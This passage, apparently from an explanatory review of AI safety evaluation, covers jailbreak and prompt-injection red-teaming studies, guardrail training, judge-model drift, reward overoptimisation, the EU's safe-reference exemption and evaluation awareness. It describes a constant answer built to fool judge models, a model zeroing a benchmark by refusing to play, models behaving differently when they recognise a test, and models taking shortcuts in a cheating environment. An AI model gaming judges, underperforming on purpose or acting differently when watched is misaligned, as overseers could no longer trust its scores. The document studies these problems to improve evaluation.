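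The researchers saved both sides at seven stages and ran every saved attacker against every saved guardrail. Later attackers succeeded more often against earlier guardrails. For example, the attacker with 150 strategies succeeded in 84% of cases against the guardrail from the 50-strategy stage. Later guardrails also resisted earlier attackers better. Both sides had therefore made historical progress, without the forgetting that occurred in many of the robot experiments.

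To test for more than that, Qi and colleagues kept whole families of attacks out of training. They sorted attacks into families by mechanism, so that a reworded version of a familiar attack would not count as new. They then applied 30 strategies from the unseen families to 100 harmful requests:

| How the guardrail trained | Success of unseen attacks |
|---|---|
| Guardrail at the 50-strategy stage | 54% |
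| Further training with the same 50 strategies | 49% |
| Growing pool, without feedback from the current guardrail | 38% |
| Growing pool, with feedback | 26% |

Training against the growing pool reduced the success rate of unseen attacks by 28 points, while training against the fixed pool reduced it by 5. But the growing pool was four times as large by the end, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a changing attacker from the effect of a more varied one.

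Another of their experiments helps separate the two. The guardrail caught an average of 84.7% of harmful prompts across nine public benchmarks before training, 92.5% after training against a fixed attacker with all 200 strategies, and 95.0% after training against the growing pool. Training against a fixed attacker with enough variety therefore produced about three quarters of the improvement.

The unseen attacks were static, but another test gives some idea of what an adaptive attacker can do against models that weren't trained against it. Qi and colleagues ran their own attacker on four defended models from two earlier projects, MAGIC and LSA, whose developers had also trained attackers and defenders together. Qi's attacker succeeded in 92% to 100% of cases, with at most 60 queries per case.

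### Gains that levelled off

Man and colleagues worked on a guardrail that checks each action an AI agent proposes and explains its refusals. These explanations can help an honest user's agent correct a mistake, but they can also help an attacker decide what to try next. Both the guardrail and the attacker followed written advice, which a language model revised after each round of training, while the underlying models stayed the same.

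The attacker and the guardrail each went through four updates on 65 training tasks, and the researchers then ran every saved attacker against every saved guardrail. The attackers' average success rate was 51.0% against the initial guardrail, 36.5% after the guardrail's first update and 32.7% after its second. The last two updates did not lower the average further, and it stayed between 32.7% and 37.5%.

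Each new attacker did slightly better than the one before it against the current guardrail, by 1.6, 4.7 and 1.6 points. One task is worth about 1.5 points, so these gains amount to one, three and one extra successes. The levelling off is fairly clear, but the evidence that attackers kept gaining rests on about five extra successes.

No attacker was the strongest against every guardrail. The attacker from the third update did best against the first three guardrails, while those from the second and fourth updates did best against the two later guardrails. An evaluator who used only one fixed attacker would have underestimated how vulnerable some guardrails were.

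All of these figures come from the training tasks. Man and colleagues also ran a test on new tasks, replacing the attacker's language model with GLM-5. With the same agent and guardrail models as in training, the attack success rate fell from 39.3% with the initial guardrail to 31.1% with the trained one. This 8.2-point drop is a little under half of the 18.3-point reduction on the training tasks. The comparison is loose because the tasks differed and the attacker in the new test could not learn from one attempt to the next.

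An untrained guardrail that gave a fixed refusal message with no explanation did about as well, at 30.3%. Training therefore mostly removed the extra risk that explanations had created. It also made the guardrail more useful, since agents under attack completed 68.4% of legitimate tasks with the trained version, compared with 58.6% with the fixed-message version.

Training only against the initial attacker reduced the attack success rate to 35.8%, which accounts for a little less than half of the 8.2-point improvement. Man and colleagues trained each version once, so that share could be somewhat different in another run.

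### Does separate training make each side overfit?

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) argues that attackers and defenders trained in isolation overfit to each other's flaws. In its method, Self-RedTeam, one language model plays both roles. As attacker it disguises a request, as defender it answers the disguised version, and a judge model scores the exchange.

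They also give a theoretical argument for training the attacker and defender together. Suppose that a score of zero or more counts as safe and that the defender can always get zero by refusing. If training reaches a point where neither side can do better by changing its strategy, the defender must be scoring at least zero, because otherwise it could do better by refusing. The attacker can't lower that score with a different prompt, so the judge model would score the defender's response to any prompt as safe. Training is not guaranteed to reach this point, and the nine rounds of attack and defence in Go ended far from it.

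In experiments by Liu and colleagues, attackers trained against a fixed defender gradually settled into a few types of attack. Attacks from self-play were 21.8% more varied, as measured by similarity in meaning. Liu and colleagues also report that self-play defenders were more robust on several safety benchmarks than defenders trained on static attacks, with an improvement of 65.5% on WildJailbreak.

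These results fit the claim about overfitting but only partly test it, because less varied attacks may still work on many models. A direct test would be to train an attacker against one defender and compare its success rates against that defender and others.

He and colleagues tested the defender's side more directly by training Qwen3-4B on static attacks and successful attacks from RL-Hammer, an attacker trained with reinforcement learning. RL-Hammer's attacks were concentrated on two templates. After training, the kinds of attacks Qwen3-4B had seen succeeded less often, but the success rate of one unseen family rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. He and colleagues conclude that the training did not improve robustness against unseen strategies.

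The other results are more favourable. The average success rate of all the unseen static attacks fell from 33.3% to 19.6%. A new adaptive search succeeded in 40.0% of cases against the trained model, compared with 57.5% against the original. Some of the decline may reflect the model completing fewer tasks of any kind, including the attacker's, rather than resisting attacks, because its success on ordinary tasks also fell from 61.9% to 49.5%.

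He and colleagues then rewarded the attacker for variety as well as success. They trained a new defender on the attacks from each phase of the attacker's training and tested it on an unseen family of attacks. With the variety reward, attack success against these defenders fell from 50% in the first phase to 20% in the last. Without it, attack success rose from 20% to 25%. The researchers expected these opposite trends, but the two runs started so far apart that they ended only five points apart.

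### How much of the gain carried over

| Study | Known attacks or attackers | New attacks or attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues, MetaSecAlign | 2% success on a static test | 96% with adaptive search |
| He and colleagues, training with RL-Hammer | Success fell | 33.3% to 19.6% (static); 57.5% to 40.0% (adaptive) |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.05% of direct attempts by GPT-Red | 20.8% to 20.0% on IPI, compared with GPT-5.5 |
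| Qi and colleagues, growing pool | Later guardrails resisted earlier attackers better | 54% to 26% (static) |
| Man and colleagues | 51.0% to 32.7% | 39.3% to 31.1% (adaptive) |
| Liu and colleagues | | Better benchmark results than with static training |

Only Man and colleagues measured the same change in the guardrail on both sides of the table, so only their results allow even a rough estimate of the share that carried over. For GPT-5.6, the share looks close to zero on IPI, though IPI tests indirect injection and the 0.05% figure is for direct injection. MetaSecAlign's 96% shows that the defence fails against a determined attacker, but without a matching figure for an undefended model, we can't tell whether the defence helped at all.

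The largest drop in the success rate of new attacks, 28 points, followed training on the most varied attacks and was measured with a static test. The guardrails and models tested against new adaptive attackers either improved less or still failed in a large share of cases. Developers who lack the resources for a coevolving attacker may get much of the benefit by training against a large and varied set of fixed attackers.

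## Do comparisons with a baseline model, and grades from a fixed judge model, drift too?

Many of the attack success rates in these experiments came from a judge model, which decided whether each answer was harmful. Developers also use judge models to compare two models' answers to questions that have no single right answer. Both kinds of score can drift. A baseline becomes less useful as other models overtake it, and a developer who keeps optimising for a judge's verdicts can end up with a model that scores better but is worse.

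### Win rates against one baseline

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard test how well models respond to open-ended requests. For each request, a judge model compares the tested model's answer with the baseline's and picks the better one. The score is the tested model's win rate, with ties counting half, as in the persuasion test that used GPT-4 as its baseline.

AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 requests and uses GPT-4-1106-Preview as its baseline, while the original Arena-Hard has 500 and uses the older GPT-4-0314. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4-1106-Preview as the judge for both, so on AlpacaEval the judge was comparing other models' answers with its own.

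The single baseline saves money because comparing 22 models with each other takes 231 comparisons per request, while comparing 21 of them with the remaining one takes only 21. But the win rate gives little information about models much better or much worse than the baseline.

Suppose a judge prefers model A's answers to model B's 60% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise results into ratings, predicts how both will do against a baseline. If B beats the baseline 50% of the time, A should beat it 60% of the time, but if B beats it 95% of the time, A should beat it only 96.6% of the time. With 500 requests, chance typically shifts the difference between the two win rates by about 3 points in the first case and 1.3 points in the second. A's 10-point lead is therefore clear, but a 1.6-point lead could easily be due to chance. A's lead is also hard to detect when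 nearly every model loses to the baseline.

### Why average models make better baselines

In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) measured this on the 750 requests of Arena-Hard v2.0. They used each of 22 models as the baseline in turn, with five judges. They checked each resulting ranking against two others, one based on comparisons between all pairs of models and one based on human votes on Chatbot Arena.

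The strongest and weakest models made the worst baselines. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, o3 was the strongest of the 22 models and beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 requests. Comparisons with o3 on those requests don't help rank the other 21 models, because all of them lost.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a comparison informative if two models get different verdicts against the baseline on the same request. Comparisons were informative 45% of the time with o3 as the baseline and 61% of the time with o3 Mini, the highest share of any baseline. They calculate that 617 informative requests are needed to reliably detect that one model is better than another if it does better on 55% of them. That means about 1,370 requests in total with o3 as the baseline and about 1,010 with o3 Mini, both more than Arena-Hard v2.0 contains.

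They also compared how much the baseline and the judge affect agreement with the human ranking, measured by Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. When every model was compared with every other, agreement ranged from 0.33 with the worst judge to 0.51 with the best, a difference of 0.18. For any one judge, switching from the worst baseline to the best raised agreement by 0.18 to 0.31. They conclude that the baseline matters about as much as the judge, and often more.

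This comparison is a little unfair to the baselines, because the gap between the best and worst options tends to be larger among 22 than among five. But most developers put far more thought into choosing a judge than a baseline, and the results suggest that the baseline deserves similar care. Even the best judge's all-pairs ranking agreed with human voters on only about three quarters of the pairs of models.

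A good baseline is "mediocre", meaning average among the models under test, so it becomes weak as models improve, even if nobody tunes a model to beat it. By October 2024, the best verified model on Arena-Hard had a win rate of 82.6% against the baseline, GPT-4-0314.

Drift is less of a problem for a developer who only wants to know whether a new model is better than its predecessor. The predecessor is then the natural baseline, and the win rate against it directly measures which model is better, provided the judge is reliable.

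### A constant answer that beats real models

Zheng and colleagues tested whether a judge could be badly wrong by building a "null model", a program that returns the same text whatever the request. The text doesn't answer any request, so people would never prefer it to a real answer. The researchers designed it to confuse the judge about what it was comparing.

| Benchmark | Constant answer | Best verified model, October 2024 |
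|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench (score out of 10) | 9.55 | 8.96 |

Texts that simply praised themselves won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval. The researchers deliberately designed the successful text, then ran an automated search that used the judge's feedback to improve it. They assumed they had no access to the benchmarks' requests, so they ran the search on ten or fewer public requests instead. They had tuned the text to the judge and its instructions, so keeping the benchmarks' requests secret would not have stopped them.

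AlpacaEval's length adjustment, which is meant to stop models from winning by writing long answers, made the problem worse. The constant answer won 76.9% of comparisons before the adjustment. Because it was short, the adjustment raised its score by almost ten points.

All of the null model's score is reference-specific gain. Anyone who read a few of its answers would notice that it hadn't earned the score, so it shows how far a judge can be misled rather than what developers usually do. A more realistic risk is that ordinary training teaches a model the style a judge favours. In October 2024, the best community submission to AlpacaEval had an adjusted win rate of 78.5%, 21 points above the best verified model. It may have been a better model or one better suited to the judge, and we can't tell which from the win rate alone.

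### What happens when optimisation goes too far

Optimizing a model against a fixed judge can make the model worse, whereas in most of the test-reuse examples it only inflates the score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* using *reward models*, which are judge models that developers train to predict which answers people prefer and then use to score answers during training.

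Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its scores as the true reward. They used its preferences to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimised a language model against each of these. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the true reward rose at first and later fell.

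For reinforcement learning, the true reward followed this curve:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$$

*R* is the improvement in true reward over the starting model, π_init, in standard deviations of the true reward. The KL divergence, *D*_KL, measures how much the behaviour of the optimised model, π, differs from the starting model's. It is the average, over the optimised model's answers, of the natural logarithm of how many times more likely the optimised model is to give each answer than the starting model is. It is zero if the two models behave identically, and its unit is the nat.

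The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Since log 1 = 0, α is the true reward at *d* = 1. The larger β is, the sooner the true reward stops rising. Setting the slope of the curve to zero puts the peak at

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = \beta d^*$$

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the curve looks like this:

| *d* | KL divergence (nats) | True reward |
|---|---|---|
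| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0 |

The true reward peaks at a KL divergence of 20 nats. By 148 nats, the optimised model is no better than the starting model, and further optimisation makes it worse. Under this formula, the gain always disappears at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues also studied best-of-*n* sampling, in which a model writes *n* answers and the reward model picks one. The curve for this method was *d*(α − β*d*), with different constants. They chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

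Larger reward models gave better results, as did more training data once there were more than about 2,000 comparisons. Making the language model larger hardly changed where the true reward peaked.

Independent, normally distributed noise in the judge's scores can't explain the fall in true reward. If each score were the true reward plus such noise, choosing high scores would partly mean choosing lucky answers, so the true reward would rise more slowly than the score, but it would never go down. The fall suggests that the judge's errors follow some other pattern, and that optimisation finds answers the judge rates far too highly.

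Later work has supported the early part of the curve and clarified what limits it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model of the problem, the gain in true reward can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here *K* is the KL divergence, *M* is the number of human comparisons behind the reward model, σ is the spread of true rewards, and *p* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit explains why reward initially grows like the square root of the KL divergence. The second limit comes from the data, because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers and can't help a developer pick out good answers that aren't among them. The best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws increases.

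Collecting more data is therefore an inefficient way to make a judge last longer, since ten times as many comparisons allow only about 2.3 more nats of useful optimisation. In experiments where a 70-billion-parameter model supplied the true reward, this square-root-of-a-logarithm law explained 97% to 99% of the variation. But the bound only shows where the gain must level off, not why the true reward then falls.

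Aouad and colleagues report that other researchers have found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. They also report that combining several reward models or scoring uncertain answers cautiously can reduce the damage. But the fall isn't inevitable. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives the conditions under which the true reward has a turning point for best-of-*n* and similar methods. These conditions also allow for a reward that falls first and then rises.

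A developer can't use the curve to decide when to stop trusting a safety score. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* sampling to achieve the same improvement, so no single KL limit is safe for every method. The developer also can't know the curve's constants without an independent measure of the true reward, which in practice means human graders or at least a different judge.

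### One safety judge for training and testing

Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, tried several judges on the same models. They trained an attacker and a defender together, rewarding the attacker for using a wide range of strategies and keeping past successful attacks for the defender to practise on. Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier, provided the verdicts for training and also graded the main tests. The researchers then had two other judges grade the trained defenders. These are the attack success rates on WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, for a defender based on Qwen2.5-7B:

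| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (used in training) | 70.1% | 6.8% |
| WildGuard | 86.3% | 25.7% |
| GPT-4o | 65.6% | 25.7% |

The defender improved a lot according to all three judges, but nearly four times as many attacks succeeded according to the two new judges as according to the training judge. Yu and colleagues attribute the near-zero rates in their main results to using the same judge for training and testing. They also suggest that a classifier with only a few verdicts can't distinguish well between models that are already fairly safe.

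Another of their experiments suggests that tuning to the judge is the smaller part of the problem. They repeated the training with WildGuard as the judge and graded the result with Qwen3Guard. This second defender's attack success rate was 7.4%, about the same as the 6.8% allowing for variation between training runs. It should have been much higher if the 6.8% had come mainly from tuning to Qwen3Guard. Qwen3Guard may be more lenient about the kinds of answers that remain after safety training, whichever judge the developer trains with.

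The experiment is inconclusive because training with either judge may teach the defender behaviors that Qwen3Guard fails to detect. Using WildGuard to grade the defender trained with it would help. A result far below 25.7% would be evidence that the defender had become tuned to its training judge.

The gap also depends on the defender model. For a defender based on Llama-3.1-8B, the attack success rate after training was 11.8% when graded by Qwen3Guard, 12.0% by WildGuard and 4.8% by GPT-4o, so the training judge wasn't the most lenient.

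Even the same judge can give quite different results if its instructions change. On 320 undisguised harmful requests, GPT-4o's figure for the Qwen defender fell from 25.6% before training to 12.2% after it under one grading procedure, and from 40.5% to 6.2% under another. Qwen3Guard's figure fell from 25.0% to 0.9%.

The ranking of methods was more stable than the success rates. DACE had a lower attack success rate than MAGIC, an earlier method, in 22 of 24 comparisons using the two new judges, with one tie and one loss. A developer could reasonably use Qwen3Guard's results to choose between these methods, but not to claim that only 7% of attacks succeed.

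### Correcting a judge's errors

If a judge's error rates are known, evaluators can correct its score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend doing this with a sample of answers that both people and the judge have graded. Let *q*₁ be the share of good answers that the judge accepts and *q*₀ the share of bad answers that it rejects. If the judge accepts a share *p̂* of all answers, the corrected estimate of the share that are really good is

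$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\hat{p} + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

This works even if one model gives far more good answers than another, as long as *q*₀ and *q*₁ stay the same, but tuning a model to the judge can change them.

Suppose a model answers safely 60% of the time, and a judge accepts 95% of safe answers and rejects 90% of unsafe ones. The judge reports 61% safe answers, and the formula corrects this to 60%. The developer then trains the model on the judge's verdicts. Suppose 70% of the model's answers are now safe, but the remaining unsafe ones are mostly of a kind the judge often misses, so it rejects only half of them. The judge now reports 81.5% safe answers. With the old error rates, the formula changes this to 84%, which is further from the true 70% than the raw score.

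To avoid this, evaluators need people to grade a fresh sample of the new model's answers. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 human-graded answers are enough for a confidence interval less than 10 points wide.

### The EU's "safe reference models"

Comparisons with an earlier model can also determine which safety duties a developer has. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission says the code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Under this chapter, a developer can skip some duties if a new model is about as safe as a baseline called a "safe reference model", or safer.

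The developer makes this comparison separately for each type of risk, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. A model can be a safe reference if:

- it was on the market before the chapter appeared in July 2025, or it has been through the full risk assessment with acceptable results and the EU's AI Office has received the report;
- the developer knows enough about its design, abilities and safeguards, which the Code assumes for the developer's own models; and
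- there are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

A new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if:

- the developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm in question;
- it scores no higher than the reference on any of the relevant "light-weight benchmarks", apart from negligible errors and minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk; and
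- there are no known differences between the models that could be expected to increase the risk materially, and no other reasonable grounds to think it has increased.

The developer must also leave a wide safety margin for uncertainty, including measurement error.

A developer whose model qualifies doesn't need independent external evaluators to test it for that risk, and doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to it after release. If the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the developer is also exempt from the six-monthly report updates otherwise required for the most capable models. The developer doesn't have to publish a summary of its report on a qualifying model. It still has to assess the model itself and explain to the AI Office how the model meets the conditions. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find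 another or complete the duties it skipped.

An ageing baseline causes less trouble for this exemption than it does on Arena-Hard. A new model qualifies only if it is no more capable than the reference, so an old reference makes the exemption harder to get. Frontier models that clearly outperform their predecessors shouldn't qualify.

The benchmark condition leaves some room for tuning. A developer could lower a model's scores by training it to refuse the benchmark's questions, just as Claude Fable 5.1 scored zero on MakeMeSay by refusing to play. To prevent this, the Code requires developers to use state-of-the-art methods to bring out a model's full abilities, including fine-tuning and access to versions with fewer safeguards. These methods should catch simple refusal training, but only if the developer applies them well to its own model.

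Tuned safeguards would be harder to catch because the third condition covers only *known* differences between the models. If a new model resists every attack the developer has on file but is weaker than the reference against new ones, the developer may not know of the difference. The Code requires the developer to test safeguards under adversarial pressure, but an internal team may use the same attackers the developer used in training.

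Small increases in risk could also add up if each new model became the reference for the next. If five successive models each gained two points on a benchmark, the fifth would score ten points above the original. The Code doesn't explicitly rule this out, but it requires a new reference to have completed the full risk assessment. Elsewhere, it describes the exemptions as covering parts of that assessment. On a strict reading, then, a model that used an exemption could not become a reference unless it had been on the market before July 2025.

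The exemption's main weakness is that it removes external evaluation, the check most likely to reveal tuning. External evaluators can try attacks and questions that the developer has never used, and the Code bars developers from training on the evaluators' test runs without permission. The Code has no such rule against training on the benchmarks that decide whether a model qualifies for the exemption.

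## How can real improvement be told apart from tuning to the reference?

An external evaluator who suspects that a developer has tuned a model to a known attacker can check by running that attacker and a fresh one against both the new model and its predecessor. The fresh attacker must be one the developer never used, and it must succeed against the predecessor as often as the known attacker does.

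### The two-by-two test

In this invented example, the percentages are the share of attacks that make each model fail:

| | Known attacker | Fresh attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 40% |
| New model | 2% | 25% |
| Gain in percentage points | 38 | 15 |

A general improvement should lower both rates by about the same amount. Here, only 15 of the 38 points gained against the known attacker (39%) carry over to the fresh one. The other 23 points are the reference-specific gain:

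$$(40 - 2) - (40 - 25) = 23$$

With 200 attempts in each cell, the 95% margin of error on those 23 points is about 11 points either way, and with 1,000 attempts it is about 5. These margins account only for chance variation with these two attackers, so testing with several fresh attackers is better than testing with one.

The comparison of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red and IPI was weaker than this. It was missing one of the four results, GPT-5.5's rate against GPT-Red, and nobody had matched the two sets of attacks.

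### Why the scale matters near zero

The share that carries over depends on how the evaluator measures a gain. The main alternative to percentage points is log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of failure:

$$\text{log-odds}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The old model's odds of failing are 2 to 3. The new model's odds are 1 to 49 against the known attacker, about 33 times lower, and 1 to 3 against the fresh attacker, half the old model's odds. In log-odds, the gain is 3.49 against the known attacker and 0.69 against the fresh one, so only about 20% of the gain carries over to the fresh attacker.

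Percentage points and log-odds differ most near zero, because a failure rate can't fall below 0% but its log-odds can keep falling. Suppose further tuning cuts the new model's failure rate against the known attacker from 2% to 0.2%, while its rate against the fresh attacker stays at 25%. The share of the improvement that carries over to the fresh attacker barely changes in percentage points, from 39% to 38%, but falls from 20% to 12% in log-odds.

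But log-odds are very sensitive to small counts. If the 2% comes from two failures in 100 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.6% and 7%. That uncertainty alone means the log-odds share could be between about 15% and 32%, while the share in percentage points stays between 38% and 45%. If the known attacker never succeeds, the log-odds gain is infinite.

Percentage points are more useful for estimating how many attacks will get through, and log-odds are more useful for judging how narrow the training was. A reader can calculate both from the four rates.

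Matching the attackers on the old model makes the choice of scale less important. If both start at 40%, a lower rate against the known attacker on the new model means a larger gain in both percentage points and log-odds. Without matching, whether there is a reference-specific gain at all can depend on the scale. If one rate falls from 40% to 20% and the other from 10% to 4%, the gains are 20 and 6 percentage points, but they are identical in log-odds.

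### What can spoil the match

A fresh attacker may match the reference only by luck. If fresh attackers succeed 30% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the evaluator picks one that scored 40% in 100 attempts, its true rate is probably about 35%. Five of the 15 points of improvement that seem to carry over would then be regression to the mean. The evaluator can avoid this error by measuring the chosen attacker again on new prompts.

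The known attacker may also have scored 40% partly because somebody developed it against the old model, as OpenAI did with its prompts for o3-mini. If so, it will probably do worse against any other model. To check for this, the evaluator can run both attackers on a third model that wasn't trained against either. If the known attacker does much worse there too, tuning isn't needed to explain its poor results against the new model.

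Two attackers can also have the same average success rate but succeed on different requests. If the known attacker mostly succeeds with phishing and the fresh one with medical misinformation, a general improvement on phishing will lower the known attacker's rate more and look like tuning. Comparing the rates within each category of request helps.

Most of these faults tend to make tuning look worse than it is, but the lucky match hides some of it. A fresh attacker also hides tuning if it is a variant of the known one, so the DARWIN experiments held out whole families of attacks.

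### The attacker may have fallen behind

A frozen attacker can do worse each year simply because the models it faces are more capable. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, an earlier version of their study of more than 600 attacker-target pairs, measured this effect on more than 500 pairs. They used two published attack methods, 50 harmful requests and up to 25 tries per request. They defined the gap between the MMLU-Pro scores of attacker *a* and target *t* as

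$$\delta = \text{log-odds}(a) - \text{log-odds}(t)$$

For each target, they modelled the log-odds of a successful attack as a linear function of δ. Attack success dropped sharply for targets scoring above about 62%, where the target overtook the strongest attacker. When δ was below −3.5, as for an attacker scoring 20% against a target scoring 90%, attacks succeeded at most 20% of the time.

Suppose the line has a slope of one, and an attacker that scores 60% on MMLU-Pro succeeds in 40% of attacks on a model that also scores 60%. If the next model scores 80%, the same attacker will succeed in only 20% of attacks, but an attacker that also scores 80% will still succeed in 40%.

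The Llama 2 models and the smaller Llama 3 model were much harder to break than their capability scores predicted, which the researchers attributed to heavy safety tuning. More capable targets also tend to be newer and may have had better safety training, so some of the apparent effect of capability may come from that training.

The two-by-two test can't detect when the known attacker has become outdated. If the fresh attacker is only as capable as the known one, both are outdated, and the whole gain seems to carry over to the fresh one. The gain is real against attackers of that strength, but a third column with the strongest attacker now available would show whether it holds against better ones.

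### The model may reply less often

A model can also look more robust because it, or a filter in front of it, stops replying. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested three Anthropic models on the same 7,826 harmful requests, using two attack methods. In tree search, an attacker model writes several versions of a prompt and develops the most promising ones based on the target's replies. In one-shot persuasion, the attacker rewords the request once, without feedback. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models rated the reply harmful.

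| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that got a reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Tree search, all attempts | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Tree search, replies only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion, all attempts | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Persuasion, replies only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

From Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, the success rate of tree search fell by 41% across all attempts but by only 4% among replies. Nearly all of that improvement came from Fable 5 replying less often. The improvement against persuasion, by contrast, remained large among replies.

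The calculation counts a written refusal as a reply and leaves out only blank responses, which may not have come from the model itself. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, when Fable 5's safeguards flagged a request sent through the API that most evaluators used, the evaluator got a refusal and no answer. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable's safeguards as especially strong for cybersecurity and biology. The safeguards could largely explain why, in Franco's results, attacks on cybersecurity topics succeeded 9.24% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.28% against Fable 5.

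A blocked attack has failed, so the success rate across all attempts better measures the safety of the whole product. The rate among replies can also mislead. Suppose 8 of 100 attacks succeed, and the developer adds a filter that blocks 40 attacks that would have failed anyway. The overall success rate stays at 8%, but the rate among replies rises to 13%, even though the model hasn't changed. Readers need both figures, along with the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. Franco tested only harmful requests, so the results don't show whether Fable 5 was also less useful.

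Another problem with comparing Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 is that the attacker changed. Franco attacked Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with one open-weight model and, some months later, attacked Fable 5.1 with a newer one. Neither Fable model was tested against both attackers, so Fable 5.1 may be weaker than Fable 5, or the newer attacker may be stronger than the old one.

Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have helped both methods about equally. But when blank responses are left out, the gap between the two Fable models is far smaller for tree search (9.74% and 12.07%) than for persuasion, although Franco goes slightly further and says it disappears. Success on child-safety requests under tree search also roughly halved, which a stronger attacker can't explain. Franco concludes that the direction of the overall change is more certain than its size, and that running the newer attacker on Fable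 5 would settle the matter.

### The attacker may fail by itself

Attackers are language models too, and they don't always attack. When Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *ADVERSA*, asked GPT-4 to write attacks in preliminary tests, it refused about 85% of the time. Owiredu-Ashley therefore trained a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on examples of attacks. (Panfilov and colleagues also removed their attackers' safety training before using them.)

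The trained attacker had a different weakness. In trial conversations of up to 30 turns, it gradually dropped its objective after about 15 turns and began to copy the target's friendly tone. By the end it was thanking the target for its "thoughtful insights". Owiredu-Ashley calls this *attacker drift* and attributes it to the training examples, which were all single prompts.

For the main experiment, Owiredu-Ashley limited conversations to ten turns and told the attacker not to copy the target's tone. The experiment had 15 conversations, one for each combination of five objectives and three target models. The attacker succeeded twice against Claude Opus 4.6 and once each against Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. The attacker refused to attack three times, always in conversations with Gemini.

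Each refusal used up a turn and made Gemini look more resistant than it was. The paper reports that Gemini lost 3 of 10 possible attack turns this way, but it also reports an average of 8.2 rounds over five conversations, or 41 rounds in total, so the effect was probably small. As Owiredu-Ashley acknowledges, the experiment can't rank the three models because it had only one conversation per combination.

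The attacker may have refused because the wording of Gemini's replies triggered the attacker's remaining safety training. If so, an attacker whose weights never change could still fail more often when a new model words its refusals differently.

Evaluators can detect this by counting each stage of an attack separately:

$$\text{success rate} = A \times R \times H$$

*A* is the share of attempts in which the attacker produces a real attack, *R* is the share of those attacks that get a reply, and *H* is the share of those replies that are harmful. For tree search on Fable 5, leaving aside any failures by the attacker, *R* was about 52% and *H* was 9.74%, which multiply to give the overall rate of 5.02%. A drop in *A* means the attacker got worse, whatever happened to the model.

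### The model may recognise the test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. This recognition may appear in the model's answer or written reasoning, or only in its internal activity. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its score will overestimate how well it behaves in real use.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses a figure from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In Anthropic's automated audits, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this was connected to something it chose to do. In Mythos 5.2's case, 43% of transcripts reached that score, compared with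 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

The 43% does not show whether the model's awareness made it behave better or worse, or by how much. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of either. The figure also omits transcripts in which the model recognised the test but didn't act on it, because those would score below 6. It comes from Anthropic's own audits, so it doesn't show how often the model would recognise another evaluator's attacks.

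To find out what awareness does to a score, researchers have to change what the model believes and see what happens. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, did this in an environment that tempts models to cheat. In half of the comparison, the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. These are the shares of runs in which each model took a shortcut:

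| | Without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
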